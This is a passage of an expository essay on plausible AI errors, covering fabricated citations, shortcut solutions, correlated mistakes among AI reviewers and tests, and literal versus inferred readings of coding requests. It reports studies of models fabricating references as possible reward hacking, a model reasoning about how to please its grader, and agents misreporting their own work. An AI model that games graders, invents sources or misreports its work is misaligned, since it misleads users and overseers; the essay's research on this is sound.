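A made-up reference is almost a pure case of a plausible error, because it has an author, a year, a title and a journal in the right order, and only a search can show that the work does not exist. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether training encourages made-up references. He registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from three families, with several stages of training from each. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones and a third had no correct source.

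The fabrication rate was 4.8% for pretrained models and 56.7% for the same families after later training. Naboulsi's strongest test changed only the prompt given to each model. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 points more in the later-trained models than in the pretrained ones. He also compared asking for citations with asking for a longer answer, which has more room for mistakes. The citation request still produced more fabrication, by 28.4 points in his corrected analysis and 12.6 points in his preregistered one.

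Naboulsi then built a simple preference model that scored citations only on their surface features, not on whether the cited works existed. It preferred the later-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A rater who counts references without looking them up would presumably do the same. But the model was only a stand-in for such a rater, and it doesn't show what any company's reward model prefers.

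One of his registered predictions failed. He expected that if reward were the cause, fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it rose in all conditions. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that later training teaches models to do what the prompt asks, so a model asked for references will invent some when it has none. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because proving it would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models. An AI judge with web access did most of the checking and sometimes failed to confirm real works, so some of the fabrication rates are probably too high.

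Newer and larger models have fabricated fewer references. Naboulsi cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The remaining fabrications are no easier to recognise, because they still look like real references.

### Answers that a rule can check

Many developers now train models on answers that a rule can check, as DeepSeek did for mathematics. This brings the proxy much closer to the truth, and Wen and colleagues' control suggests that it should make wrong answers less misleading. But a rule that checks only the final answer can miss errors in the explanation. According to Naboulsi, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions by frontier models that reach the right answer by an invalid route, such as trying out candidate answers instead of deriving one. The share of such solutions was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on medium ones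 and 37.4% on the hardest set. These are lower bounds, because the automatic detector missed 39% of the cases that experts confirmed.

An ordinary benchmark counts all of these solutions as correct, and they are correct for a user who wants only the number. But a user who relies on the derivation, perhaps to adapt it to a slightly different problem, gets flawed reasoning that looks plausible and ends in the correct answer. The finding doesn't show that training on checkable answers caused the shortcuts, and the weaker models took them more often than the stronger ones.

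Some recent evidence does suggest that something like motive can play a part. Naboulsi also describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a frontier-scale model on 80 tasks whose scoring they knew could be exploited. They flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. Because they chose the tasks for this flaw, the figure is weak evidence of how common such reasoning is in ordinary training. The experiment does show that a model trained on such tasks can come to reason about its grader, although the errors in the filter example would become just as convincing without that reasoning.

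Ren and colleagues also tried prompts that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the models to say they could not solve a problem. With these prompts, the models declined to answer 27.3% of problems, up from zero. Naboulsi also allowed his smaller models to say this, but they almost never did.

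## When tests and AI reviewers share the misreading

Automatic tests usually run before a colleague reads a model's work, and AI reviewers now check many changes too, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. These extra checks make up for a person's blind spots only if they don't share them.

### What a second check adds

For two checkers in a row,

chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses what the first has missed

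Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of misreadings. If their misses are independent, the second misses 30% of what the first let through, so 9% of misreadings get past both. If they miss the same misreadings, 30% get past both and the second checker adds nothing. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two authors or checkers tend to make on the same cases, and the stronger the correlation, the closer the share that gets past both checkers is to 30%.

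Two checkers can make correlated errors without influencing each other. Suppose 20 of 100 misreadings come from requests so easy to misread that every checker misreads them too, and each checker independently misses an eighth of the other 80. Each checker alone misses 30. Together they miss the same 20 plus about one more, and adding more checkers would not get the number below 20.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically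 independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Each agent received the original specification and 15 worked examples. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 screening tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Programs shared failures across different agents and programming languages, and many of these failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

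Voting among three programs still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups. About two thirds of all possible groups had no failures at all. But if failures had been independent, voting would have removed nearly all of them, and the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

The researchers used their own reference program to determine which outputs counted as failures. Where the specification was ambiguous, an agent that chose another defensible reading would have been marked wrong, so some of the shared failures may be misreadings. The agents shared mistakes even though the specification was far more precise than "remove duplicate customers".

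### Tests written from the code

A test compares a program's output on some input with an expected result, so the errors it can catch depend on where the expected result comes from. The model that wrote `drop_duplicates(subset=["email"])` for the shop owner might also write a test for that line.

The model could run the line on the five-row table, see two rows come out, and record two as the expected number. That test would pass whatever the code did, so it is useful only for detecting later changes in the code's behaviour.

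The model could instead work out the expected result from its understanding of the request and write `assert result["email"].is_unique`, which checks that no e-mail address occurs twice. This test can catch a slip, such as forgetting the `subset` argument, which would leave Ana's address in the result twice. But it can't catch the misreading, because the test and the code use the same definition of a customer.

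| Where the expected result comes from | Botched code | Clean code for the wrong task |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | passes | passes |
| The model's reading of the request | fails | passes |
| The owner, who knows the customers | fails | fails |

In an earlier example, 40 of a model's 100 tables were botched and 27 were clean solutions to the wrong task. Perfect tests based on the model's own reading of the request would catch all 40 botched tables but none of the 27 misreadings. The share of wrong tables would fall from 67% before testing to 45% among those that passed. More tests of the same kind can't lower that share further, because 45% is the chance that the model misread the request.

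Such tests can also keep the mistake in place. The table the owner wanted contains family@y twice, so the correct code fails the model's test. A programmer who fixes the line will see that test fail, and an agent told to make every test pass may put the mistake back.

Programmers rarely check the output of a compiler, the program that turns their code into machine instructions. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that a compiler preserves the code's meaning, and that an unintended change of meaning counts as a compiler bug. A model that writes accurate tests from code also preserves the code's meaning, even if the owner never intended it. The misreading happened earlier, when the owner's request was turned into code, and the tests don't refer back to that request.

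### Patches that pass

Tests written by people who know what the program is for are a much better check, but they still cover only some of its behaviour. Researchers who build program-repair systems call a change that passes the available tests a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct. "Plausible" has a narrower meaning here than in "plausible error", because the patch only has to pass the tests, even if its code looks odd.

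SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, accepts a model's patch if it passes tests written by the project's developers. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compares accepted patches with the developers' patches, using a tool called PatchDiff to generate new tests on which the two behave differently. In 46.8% of the cases where behaviour differed, the two patches were similar implementations that diverged in some detail. In 27.3%, the model's patch changed more behaviour than the developers' patch. People writing tests for a repair have little reason to test behaviour it should leave unchanged, so these extra changes can easily go undetected.

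A difference is not always an error, since a problem can have several good solutions, so the researchers judged the suspicious patches by hand. They used the issue, the surrounding code and the tests to decide whether each patch was wrong, which is much more work than running a test suite.

Errors among passing patches matter more as models improve. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that the leading system on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. At that level, if one in 20 passing patches were wrong, the wrong patches that passed would outnumber the patches that failed. The score may be inflated, since models may have seen the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 over that concern.

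Security gives a clearer idea of how often code passes its tests and is still wrong. A shop owner who asks for a login page probably won't add that strangers must not be able to read the customer list. A page that lets them read it can still log people in correctly and pass a test for that. In BaxBench, a set of tasks for writing server-side application code, researchers attacked the programs that had passed the functional tests and succeeded on around half of each model's. When Kadam tested current models on SusVibes, which uses tasks from real projects, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. These tasks focus on code where security matters, so the rate for ordinary changes is probably lower.

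### Different models, same wrong answers

A different model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code and its tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

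When one model judges another's answers without an answer key, it will tend to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself. Suppose the judge also errs on half of the questions that the other model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It would then approve 30% of the other model's wrong answers, compared with about 17% if it chose its wrong answers at random.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would presumably also cluster on them. Some of the agreement among accurate models could even come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

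Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is about 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. The version used in the study also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

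Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

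Both studies measured shared mistakes with multiple-choice questions. A program can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often two models write the same bug. The results may apply better to misreadings, because a request such as "remove duplicate customers" has only a few natural readings, somewhat like a question with a few options.

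In the earlier example of 100 shop owners, a model that always picks the most common reading misreads 45 requests, and a reviewer that does the same agrees with all 45. If the author and reviewer instead each pick a reading at random, independently and in proportion to how many owners want it, the author misreads 58.5 requests on average, and the reviewer shares the wrong reading in about 22 of them. This assumes that the reviewer forms its own reading before it sees the code. A reviewer that took its reading from the code, as the owner's colleague did, would approve more of the misreadings.

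### What AI reviewers catch

The evidence on real bugs is considerably more favourable to AI reviewers. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues covers 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, all with known bugs. The reviewer could explore the project and wasn't told whether there was a bug. A panel of three models then checked whether any of the reviewer's first five comments described the known bug.

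In February 2026, the best AI reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 47.7% of the bugs. By July, the best was Claude Opus 5, which caught 71.9%. Half of the bugs had passed human review and were reported later. On those, the best reviewer's catch rate rose from 36.4% to 64.2%.

The gap between that 64.2% and the 79.6% that Opus 5 reached on bugs people had caught also roughly measures how much people and models tend to miss the same bugs. If their misses were uncorrelated, the two figures would be about equal. A second check by this model is therefore less useful than its overall detection rate suggests, but still very useful.

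The type of bug matters too. Reviewing agents did better on severe bugs, and their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files, the project or the program's behaviour when run. People were better than agents at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs and reliability faults. In two large private code collections, the agents' detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Mia's absence from the customer table is the kind of bug that agents find hard to detect, because nothing in the changed line shows that two people share an address.

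Missing information does not explain all the failures. The agent opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but it identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. By running code, some models found bugs that others missed. Opus 5 tested yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, on archived web pages and found that it gave usable results for pages with live streams in only two of nine cases. Testing on real pages can expose wrong assumptions that rereading the code cannot reveal.

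The benchmark doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and someone has to decide which are worth acting on.

It is less clear whether a second AI reviewer should be a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Of the errors that either Claude or the other model found, both found 41%. For two reviews by Claude, the overlap was 52%.

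But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, and a cheap outside model scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews are also weak. Song excluded one run because 92% of its comments appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

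Yang and colleagues found no benefit from using different models as reviewers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol combine three independent reviews into one ranked list and checked the first five comments. Three reviews by the same model found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 53.6% of those that people had missed. Three reviews by different models found 66.8% and 52.8%. A single review found 65.6% and 49.0%, at less than a third of the cost. Song counted everything that either reviewer found, so unusual comments could not drop off the list, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

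Extra reviews also use model calls that could go towards more attempts at the task. Kadam compared ten ways of improving code quality, each using the same number of calls. Writing several versions and keeping the one that scored best, mainly on automatic code analysis, matched or beat a separate reviewing agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons of complexity, security and judged quality. These comparisons were of code quality, and a model that misreads a request can write several equally good versions of code for the wrong task.

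### What changes a model's verdict

Instructions to check carefully can help a lot, at least with older models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the introduction where the results still reported 2.25. Every error contradicted the text or a figure elsewhere in the paper. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check claims against results, tables and figures.

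That nearly doubles the rate, but 78% of the errors still went undetected, even though the contradicting evidence was in the paper. The models also gave good and bad papers almost the same score. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to papers they clearly rejected and 6.8 to papers they clearly accepted, while both models, seeing only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. In half of the reviews they wrote from the text alone, the models described figures they had not received.

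Newer models seem to need such instructions less. When Yang and colleagues asked reviewers to be more comprehensive, the share of bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 found in its first five comments rose by 5.5 to 6 points. For Opus 5, the share rose by 0.3 points on bugs that people had caught before merging and fell by 1.8 points on bugs they had missed. Neither kind of instruction includes information about what the user wanted, so neither would help much with a misreading.

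Irrelevant cues can also change a judgment. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports experiments in which models had to choose the better of two solutions to the same programming task. The researchers left both solutions unchanged and added cues to the instructions, such as a claim of authority or a hint that one solution was a refined version. The models' choices shifted towards the solution the cue favoured, which raised accuracy when that solution was the good one and lowered it when it was not. A distracting cue in a task about writing tests caused the largest drop for a GPT model, from 77.5% to 62.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the cue removed more than half of the model's advantage over chance.

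In ordinary work, the author's description of a change can supply such cues. One pull request in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues changed Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. A code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, but the condition in the code did something else. All the models endorsed the condition. In another case, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

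In the Selenium case the intention was written down, so a reviewer could have found the bug by comparing the description with the code. The same comparison would not reveal the error in the customer table, because the description would say that the change keeps one row per e-mail address, and the code does that.

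## How crashes and over-literal errors compare

The call to `remove_duplicates`, the method pandas doesn't have, would never have reached an AI reviewer, because Python stops with an error at that line. The three wrong answers to the owner's request differ in who can notice them, when, and how much harm they have done by then.

| | Crash | Over-literal error | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner gets | An error message | A table that lists Ana twice | A tidy table without Mia |
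| Who can notice | Anyone who runs the code | Anyone who looks at the table | Someone who remembers Mia, or Ana's move |
| When | At the first run | When the owner opens the table | When a parcel goes astray, or never |
| Cost | Another attempt | Another request | Lost parcels, a lost customer, and the work of finding out why |

The misreading is also the hardest to undo. The owner can quickly delete Ana's extra row. But if the new table has replaced the old one, Mia's row is gone, and a backup from before the change won't include customers added since.

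### Errors that stop the program

Programmers often complain that models invent functions or whole software libraries. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that these are a model's least harmful coding mistakes, because running the code exposes them. An agent that runs its own code can read the error message and repair the line before anyone else sees it. An invented fact in an essay is harder to catch, because the reader has to know the subject or look it up. Willison worries more about coding mistakes that don't cause an error, in code that looks good enough to lull readers into trusting it.

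The developers' complaints that Tang and colleagues collected support his point about repair. Malformed commands and similar operational errors made up only 2.9% of the episodes. When the log showed how such an episode ended, the agent had fixed the error unprompted about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for errors of all kinds. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the command line reporting these errors at once. The real gap is probably wider, because the record leaves out crashes that an agent repairs before the developer objects.

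Models working without an agent's tools still write plenty of code that crashes. In the collection Nogueira and colleagues studied, 52,669 samples failed to compile and 34,057 crashed when run, and even the larger commercial models left out imports or used variables they never declared. The researchers excluded programs that ran but gave a wrong result, because recognising one requires knowing what the program should do. Large counts of model errors therefore tend to cover errors that a computer can detect by itself.

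Willison's argument applies mainly to crashes that happen before anything depends on the code. Python raises an error for a missing method only when it runs the line that calls it, so an invented call in a rarely used part of a program can stay hidden for months. A script can also overwrite the old customer table and then crash before it has written the new one. In Tang and colleagues' data, 25% of the episodes with faulty code damaged the project or its surroundings, for example by breaking the build, compared with 8.5% of all episodes. Nearly all of that damage was easy to reverse.

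Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a survey that gives some evidence that errors in model-written code often surface late. The survey is by New Relic, which has an interest in the result because it sells software for monitoring programs in use. Technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own engineers' code at review, but the survey found that it caused nearly twice as many critical problems once it was running. The comparison is uneven because the human code had been peer reviewed, while most teams said they often shipped AI-written code without checking it line by line. The difference could be due to the missing review as much as to who wrote the code.

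### A repair that hid an error

When a model repairs a crash, the error message goes away, but the program may still be wrong. Trail of Bits describes a case from its own work in which Vendetect, its program for listing code that one repository copied from another, crashed. A developer had run it because they suspected that a new open-source tool contained their code.

When the developer asked Claude for help, Claude blamed a function that calls itself, which can exhaust Python's memory for calls if they nest too deeply. It submitted a detailed bug report with an extensive rewrite. The engineer who had written Vendetect reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The crash no longer occurred with the rewrite in place.

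But Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed, because the rewrite had broken the function's logic. The crash had come from two files in the developer's repository whose names differed only in capitalization. macOS treats such names as the same by default, so Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on, reported an error. The original function was not at fault, since its inputs kept it from calling itself more than a few times.

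For the developer, the repaired program was worse than the broken one. A crash makes it clear that the comparison failed, but an empty list from a copy detector looks like a finding that nobody copied anything, and here that was wrong. The engineer noticed the error because the project had tests and the engineer knew the function.

This is a single case, but benchmark researchers have also seen incomplete repairs. *SWE-Compass* (2025) puts fixes that treat only the symptoms of a problem in the same category as fixes that introduce new problems. That category accounted for 42% of 600 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. It is too broad to show how many of the fixes replaced a crash with a wrong result.

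In the earlier filter example, ten of a model's 100 outputs crashed and the reviewer caught all ten. Suppose an agent now reruns its code until nothing crashes, which turns five of the crashes into right answers and five into misreadings. The owner gains five good tables, and the reviewer, who misses 70% of misreadings, lets through an average of 3.5 more bad ones. That may well be a good trade, but it makes the reviewer's remaining work harder.

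### What kinds of mistakes models make

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, read 333 failed programs by three older models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. Each model had received the opening line and description of a Python function from a real project and had to write the rest. The researchers sorted the failures into ten patterns, five of which appear below.

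| Pattern | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 22.8% | 24.1% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Missed corner case | 5.6% | 19.9% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| Unrequested addition | 6.6% | 6.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| Invented function or object | 5.1% | 14.9% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Syntax error | 9.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

A program with a *missed corner case* works except on some unusual input. Codex, for example, wrote a function to check whether an address refers to the user's own computer. It recognised three standard ways of writing that address but not the computer's network name.

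Codex was the strongest of the three models, and its results partly support the idea that errors become less visible as models improve. Syntax errors were down to 3.3% and missed corner cases were up to 23.5%, but misinterpretation was also lower than in the other two models. The three patterns that usually let a program run (the top three rows) make up 35% of CodeGen's errors and 50% of both PanGu-Coder's and Codex's, so Codex didn't have a larger share of these errors than PanGu-Coder.

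The percentages are shares of all the labels that the researchers assigned, and a program could have several. They are consistent with a total of 491 labels, which would mean that about 31% of the programs misinterpreted the task in some way. The category is also wider than a misreading in the sense used so far, because it includes programs that aren't competent solutions to another task. In one example, PanGu-Coder had to write a number as text using a given set of digits, but its program returned the digit at that position in the set. With the ordinary ten digits, the program gives the right answer for 7 but crashes on 42.

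Tambon and colleagues also asked 34 practitioners and researchers about each pattern. The respondents found most patterns easy to diagnose, especially in an editor that checks code as the programmer types. They rated only missed corner cases as quite hard to diagnose. Misinterpretations were the hardest to fix, because the code was often so far from what the user wanted that it needed rewriting. Respondents also thought these two patterns were the most like human mistakes. One said they would also have forgotten to handle a newer kind of internet address.

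These answers are opinions from the 9% of people who replied, and nobody measured how many bugs the respondents could find. Respondents also reported meeting misinterpretations less often than the sample of bugs would suggest. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to the short descriptions in the sample, which gave the models little to go on. The same gap would appear if respondents had failed to notice some misinterpretations.

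Researchers have since classified the failures of much stronger models, usually agents working on real software projects. Most clearly, weak models tend to fail early in a task and strong ones late. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), more than half of the failed runs by a 30-billion-parameter model never found the right file. A related model with 550 billion parameters mostly found the right file and lines but then wrote a faulty change. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that for the GPT-5 family and the larger Qwen coding models, poor edits were the most common cause of failure on SWE-bench, at 60% to 70%. But on a set of projects in several programming languages, the main problem was finding or reading the right code. A faulty change in the right place is harder to recognize as wrong at a glance than a change to the wrong file.

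Stronger models still make visible errors. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the failures of several models on long programming tasks. For Claude Opus 4.1, 35.9% of failures were wrong solutions and 24.2% were syntax errors. For Gemini 2.5, 18.0% were wrong solutions, and more than two thirds were syntax errors or misused tools. Those models are about a year old, and different researchers define the categories differently, so the figures can't show how fast the mixture is changing.

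Tang and colleagues used a single classification to track complaints from February 2025 to April 2026. Complaints per message fell. The share of complaints about faulty code and wrong technical diagnoses also fell, while the share about agents breaking instructions and misreporting their own work rose. The trend for misread intent was not significant in either of the two settings they studied, code editors and the command line. These results fit a shift from bad code towards bad cooperation, but they give no sign that misreadings in particular make up a growing share of complaints.

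*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) comes closest to separating misreadings from other late failures. It put agents in long sessions with a simulated user who revealed requirements gradually, and had GPT-5.5 label 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations or bad assumptions for about 14%. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, misread intent had about twice that share. The benchmark figure may understate the problem in ordinary work, because benchmark designers write their requirements down and real users often don't.

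A forgotten requirement or a plain bug can be as hard to notice as a misreading, since the finished program may still run without errors. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex had to write a script that finds products running low and sends an alert by e-mail. The script ran, sent the e-mail and passed five of seven tests, but it reported only three of the six low-stock products. The model had interpreted the task correctly but never compared its output with the stock. A shop manager who received that e-mail would reorder those three products and have no reason to suspect that three more were running low.

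### Should a model take requests literally?

A model could avoid misreadings, which are hard to notice, by never guessing what the user meant. If asked to remove duplicate customers, it would remove only exact copies. Suppose the 100 shop owners from the earlier example send their requests to this literal model, and then to a model that infers the most common intention. The literal model gives 15 of them what they want, and the other model 55. As before, reviewers catch 80% of over-literal errors and 30% of misreadings.

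| Per 100 requests | Literal reader | Reader that infers |
|---|---|---|
| Right tables | 15 | 55 |
| Wrong tables | 85 | 45 |
| Wrong tables that reviewers catch | 68 | 13.5 |
| Wrong tables that slip through | 17 | 31.5 |
| Wrong share of approved tables | 53% | 36% |

The literal reader makes almost twice as many errors as inference does, but only about half as many get past the reviewers. In 100 requests, reviewers miss 17 of the literal reader's errors. They miss 70% of the errors from inference, so inference would let fewer through only if it erred on fewer than about 24 requests in 100. That would require more than three quarters of the owners to want the same thing.

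The last row of the table favours inference. An owner has more reason to trust an approved table if it came from the model that infers, because the literal reader produces so few right tables. The literal reader also sends 68 owners back to ask again. Suppose an error that slips through does k times as much harm as one that a reviewer catches. The total harm is then 68 + 17k for the literal reader and 13.5 + 31.5k for the model that infers, so the literal reader does less harm only if k is above about 3.8. k is probably much higher than that for a table of postal addresses, but it may be lower for a table that the owner needs once, to estimate how many customers there are.

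Literal errors also do less damage in this example, because removing only exact copies loses no information. In other cases a literal reading can do more damage, as when a model follows "delete the old orders" literally and deletes an old order that the customer is still waiting for.

The figures are illustrative, and the comparison depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of over-literal errors. If they caught fewer than about 63%, the literal reader would let more errors through than the reader that infers. Over-literal errors are easy to see in a table of five rows, where Ana's two entries are next to each other. In a table of 50,000 rows, they could be hundreds of rows apart, and an owner who sees that the table is shorter may assume the work is done.

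Tambon and colleagues use the term *prompt-biased code* for code that follows a request too closely and whose errors appear only on some inputs. It received 6.5% of their labels. In one example, Codex had to list each corner of a polygon with its two neighbours. The request used a four-cornered shape as its example, and Codex wrote code for exactly four corners. The function is right for any four-sided shape, so a reviewer who tries the example from the request will see the right answer. It crashes on a triangle because it looks for a fourth corner. For a five-cornered shape, it returns four groups instead of five, one of them wrong, and Python reports no error.

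A faithful translation can fail just as quietly. Trail of Bits gave Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 a C function that adds one to a whole number, and asked for the same function in Python. All three wrote a line that adds one. But this kind of number has a maximum value in C, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it. The result might wrap round to a negative number, or the program might crash. Python gives the next number. The difference matters only if another part of the program relied on the old behaviour, and the request didn't mention whether any did. Tests with everyday numbers would pass, and none of the models pointed out the difference.

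### Mistakes that no person would make

All of this assumes that a model's errors look like a competent person's work. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue almost the opposite in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They say that people mostly err at the edges of their knowledge, and that human mistakes cluster, get worse with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance, while language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence. A model that understands what makes a product profitable might still forget what money is. Their examples include chatbots that advised people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza.

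Their point about confidence agrees with the experiments on token probabilities, in which models were about as confident in failing programs as in passing ones. The point about randomness seems overstated, at least for code. GPT-4o failed far more often on tasks from real projects than on short exercises, so its errors clustered where the work was hard. In Tang and colleagues' data, developers had a 52% chance of objecting during a session if they had objected in the previous session on the same project, and a 34% chance if they had not. The same kind of error also tended to recur. Some of that may reflect difficult projects or developers who complain readily, but randomly scattered errors would not follow this pattern.

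Schneier and Sanders also concede that some of the models' strange behaviour resembles human behaviour. Models react to small changes in the wording of a question, as people do in opinion polls. They also tend to guess common place names such as "America" when the question is about somewhere less well known, which is another effect of their bias towards common text.

In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, the mathematician Terence Tao says flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface. The errors are often subtle, he says, but once found "they're really stupid. No human would have actually made that mistake." In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he says such proofs are dangerous because readers used to be able to judge a proof partly by how it was written, since terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers. AI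 "has broken that signal" because its proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

Tao's description fits a plausible error almost exactly, but it contradicts the stronger claim that models make the same mistakes as people. Reviewers know what good work looks like and where authors tend to slip. A mathematician checking a colleague's proof presumably concentrates on the difficult steps, because someone who can manage those seldom fails at the easy ones. If a model gets a difficult step right and then makes an elementary mistake, the reviewer may not be looking there. An error can therefore escape review because it is unlike a human error, as long as it doesn't look wrong on the page.

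In one of Tambon and colleagues' examples, Codex had to return a program's command-line options as a single line of text, separated by spaces. It sorted them first, which nobody had asked for and which made the result wrong. Tambon and colleagues think a human programmer would rarely do this. Yet `sorted` is a common function, it fits naturally in the line, and sorted output looks neater. The survey's respondents found all but three error patterns easy to diagnose. The exceptions were unrequested additions like this one, misinterpretations and missed corner cases, and respondents considered the last two the most human.

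Given this objection, the claim applies only to surface form, at the depth to which a reviewer actually reads. Advice to eat rocks is obviously wrong at first sight, so the claim doesn't cover it. The claim does cover the errors Tao describes and the line of pandas that drops Mia, although a person could easily have written that line.

People probably also remember the strangest-seeming errors out of proportion to how often they occur. The advice about rocks and glue became famous because anyone could see it was wrong, and Tao can call a mistake stupid only after somebody has found it.

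## Ways to make a misreading visible

The shop owner would see at once what is wrong with the two-row table if something pointed him to Mia. The model can state how it understands the request before starting work, which helps expose such a misreading early. During review, a checker can decide what the result should be before looking at it, and signs that the model is uncertain may show where to look. Other checks use information that isn't in the code, such as the owner's real data.

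### Asking, or stating the reading

Before changing the table, the model could write "I will keep one row per e-mail address". The owner can then check one short sentence instead of a finished table, and correct any misreading before rows are deleted. Unlike a question, the sentence needn't delay the work if he has no objection.

He could easily agree to that sentence without noticing the misreading, because most of his customers have one address each and it sounds like another way of saying "one row per customer". He is more likely to notice the misreading if the sentence is "If two people share an address, I will keep only the first", because that describes the case in which the two readings differ.

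The line of code also rests on assumptions that neither sentence mentions. For example, pandas treats empty fields as equal, so the code would reduce all customers without an e-mail address to a single row. A complete list would be long even for this one line, and an owner who gets such a list with every request will probably stop reading it.

Reviewers can also look for the assumptions directly. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review a model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. In three tasks, the researchers built one flaw into the plan, and the draft followed the plan faithfully, much as the two-row table follows from the e-mail reading. One group had to choose a step of the plan and state the assumption behind it. A second considered what would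 happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to continue.

Naming the assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both exercises may not have helped at all. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so reviewers' opinions seem to be a poor guide to which check works. The experiment used writing tasks with planted flaws, so it is only indirect evidence about code. But a colleague who has to say what `subset=["email"]` assumes is likely to ask whether two people can share an address.

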